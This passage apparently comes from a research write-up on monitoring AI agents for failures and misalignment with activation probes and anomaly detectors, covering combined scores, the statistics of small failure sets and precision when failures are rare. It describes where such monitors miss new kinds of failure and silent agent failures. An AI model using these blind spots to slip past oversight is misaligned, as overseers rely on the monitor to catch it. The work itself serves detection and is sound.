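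These results apply to failures of a known kind. When the researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 and lowered recall by 3.1 points, so most of the benefit disappeared after a fairly small change in the data. They warn that spam is a simple concept for modern models, and that success on it does not guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment. Generated examples may also help little there, because a misaligned model might be the only system able to write them, and their quality would be hard to check.

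None of their probes used the reference covariance. One compared each case with the average positive and the average negative without using the precision matrix, and they leave linear discriminants to future work. It is therefore still unknown whether a good covariance estimate, Kronecker or otherwise, would improve detection on model activations when only a few positives are available.

### Combining known and unforeseen failures

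A classifier that learns from known failures can treat unfamiliar cases as safe. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure looks even less like the known sick patients than a healthy person does, so the classifier calls the patient healthy. A linear discriminant makes the same error, because a large deviation in the direction opposite to the known failures lowers its score.

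Known failures can also make an anomaly detector worse. According to *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), training on labelled anomalies that resemble normal cases improves detection of similar anomalies but can greatly reduce detection of different ones. Silent agent failures may have this effect because they often look much like successful runs. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), detection improved as the labelled examples included more kinds of anomaly. With few labels, a method that learned mainly from normal data also detected new anomalies better than an ordinary classifier did.

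The simplest way to protect both abilities is to keep two separate scores. An overseer who accepts 1% false positives can allow 0.5% for the discriminant and 0.5% for the squared distance. The table shows the share of failures caught in the Gaussian illustration, with a discriminant from 100 known failures:

| Failure | Squared distance only | Discriminant only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind, shift of length 4 | 1.6% | 42% | 33% |
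| New kind, shift of length 4 | 1.6% | 1% | 1.3% |
| New kind, shift of length 20 | 97% | 1% | 95% |

Using both scores loses some recall on the known kind of failure but catches nearly all new kinds of failure with a large shift. Neither score catches a new kind with a small shift.

Published evidence on combinations is mixed. Feng and colleagues caught more new kinds of failure by adding a Mahalanobis score to their guard models, but they had far more than a handful of unsafe examples. Lau and colleagues tried nine methods that first rejected unfamiliar cases and then classified the rest, and all performed about as badly as random guessing.

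They had more success with a single classifier that treats randomly generated points as additional anomalies, so it learns to treat regions without normal data as anomalous. This improved detection of 19 of 24 unseen categories and 5 of 7 known ones. The data included network attacks, medical records and embeddings of images and text with up to 1,024 dimensions. With 4,096 features, random points would probably lie so far from the acceptable cases that the classifier would learn little from them about subtle failures.

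### Testing a detector on ten failures

A detector that catches ten out of ten failures could still have a high miss rate. If it misses a share q of all failures, the probability that it catches ten independent failures is (1 − q)¹⁰. This probability is 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26, so the result rules out only miss rates above 26% at 95% confidence. If the detector misses one of the ten, the limit rises to 39%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 failures.

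The calculation assumes that the known failures are a random sample of those the detector will face. Ten variants of one jailbreak are closer to one example than to ten, and no number of known failures can limit the miss rate for kinds of failure nobody has seen.

AUROC is also imprecise with so few failures. In the illustration, an AUROC of 0.71 measured on ten failures has a standard error of about 0.08, so an experiment could easily give 0.6 or 0.8.

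Failures used to train the discriminant cannot also provide an unbiased test of it. With only ten, the designer can train on nine, score the tenth, and repeat until each has been left out once. Scores from different fits are on different scales, so the designer should convert each score to a rank among held-out acceptable cases. In the illustration, training on nine failures instead of ten lowers the AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.70. Using these results to choose the best layer or amount of shrinkage would bias them upward. Tyagi and Heimersheim used fixed settings for their main results, reasoning that an overseer with only a handful of failures could not spare any for tuning.

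### How many alarms are real

Precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, depends on how common failures are. If a share π of runs fail,

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

Naagarajan and Streif apply this formula to a detector that combines activations, tool errors and a text embedding with equal weights. On their smaller corpus, where 144 of 165 runs failed, its precision was 0.978. The same recall and false positive rate imply far lower precision when failures are rare:

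| False positive rate | Recall | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.632 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.576 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Among 10,000 runs with 100 failures, the 10% setting would catch 63 failures and raise 990 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 156 calibration runs and would almost certainly lower recall.

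Even the precision of 0.25 is uncertain, because the corpus has only 21 successful runs. At the 10% setting, two of them exceed the threshold, which is consistent with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 30%. If 5% of runs fail, precision could then range from 0.10 to 0.74.

Using labelled failures to tune the weights of the three signals improved AUROC only slightly, from 0.859 with equal weights to 0.862.

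Probes for known failures can also have high false positive rates on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, for probes that detect harmful requests, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. If 1% of the requests that sound harmful really were, a probe that caught all of those and had a 29% false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.03.
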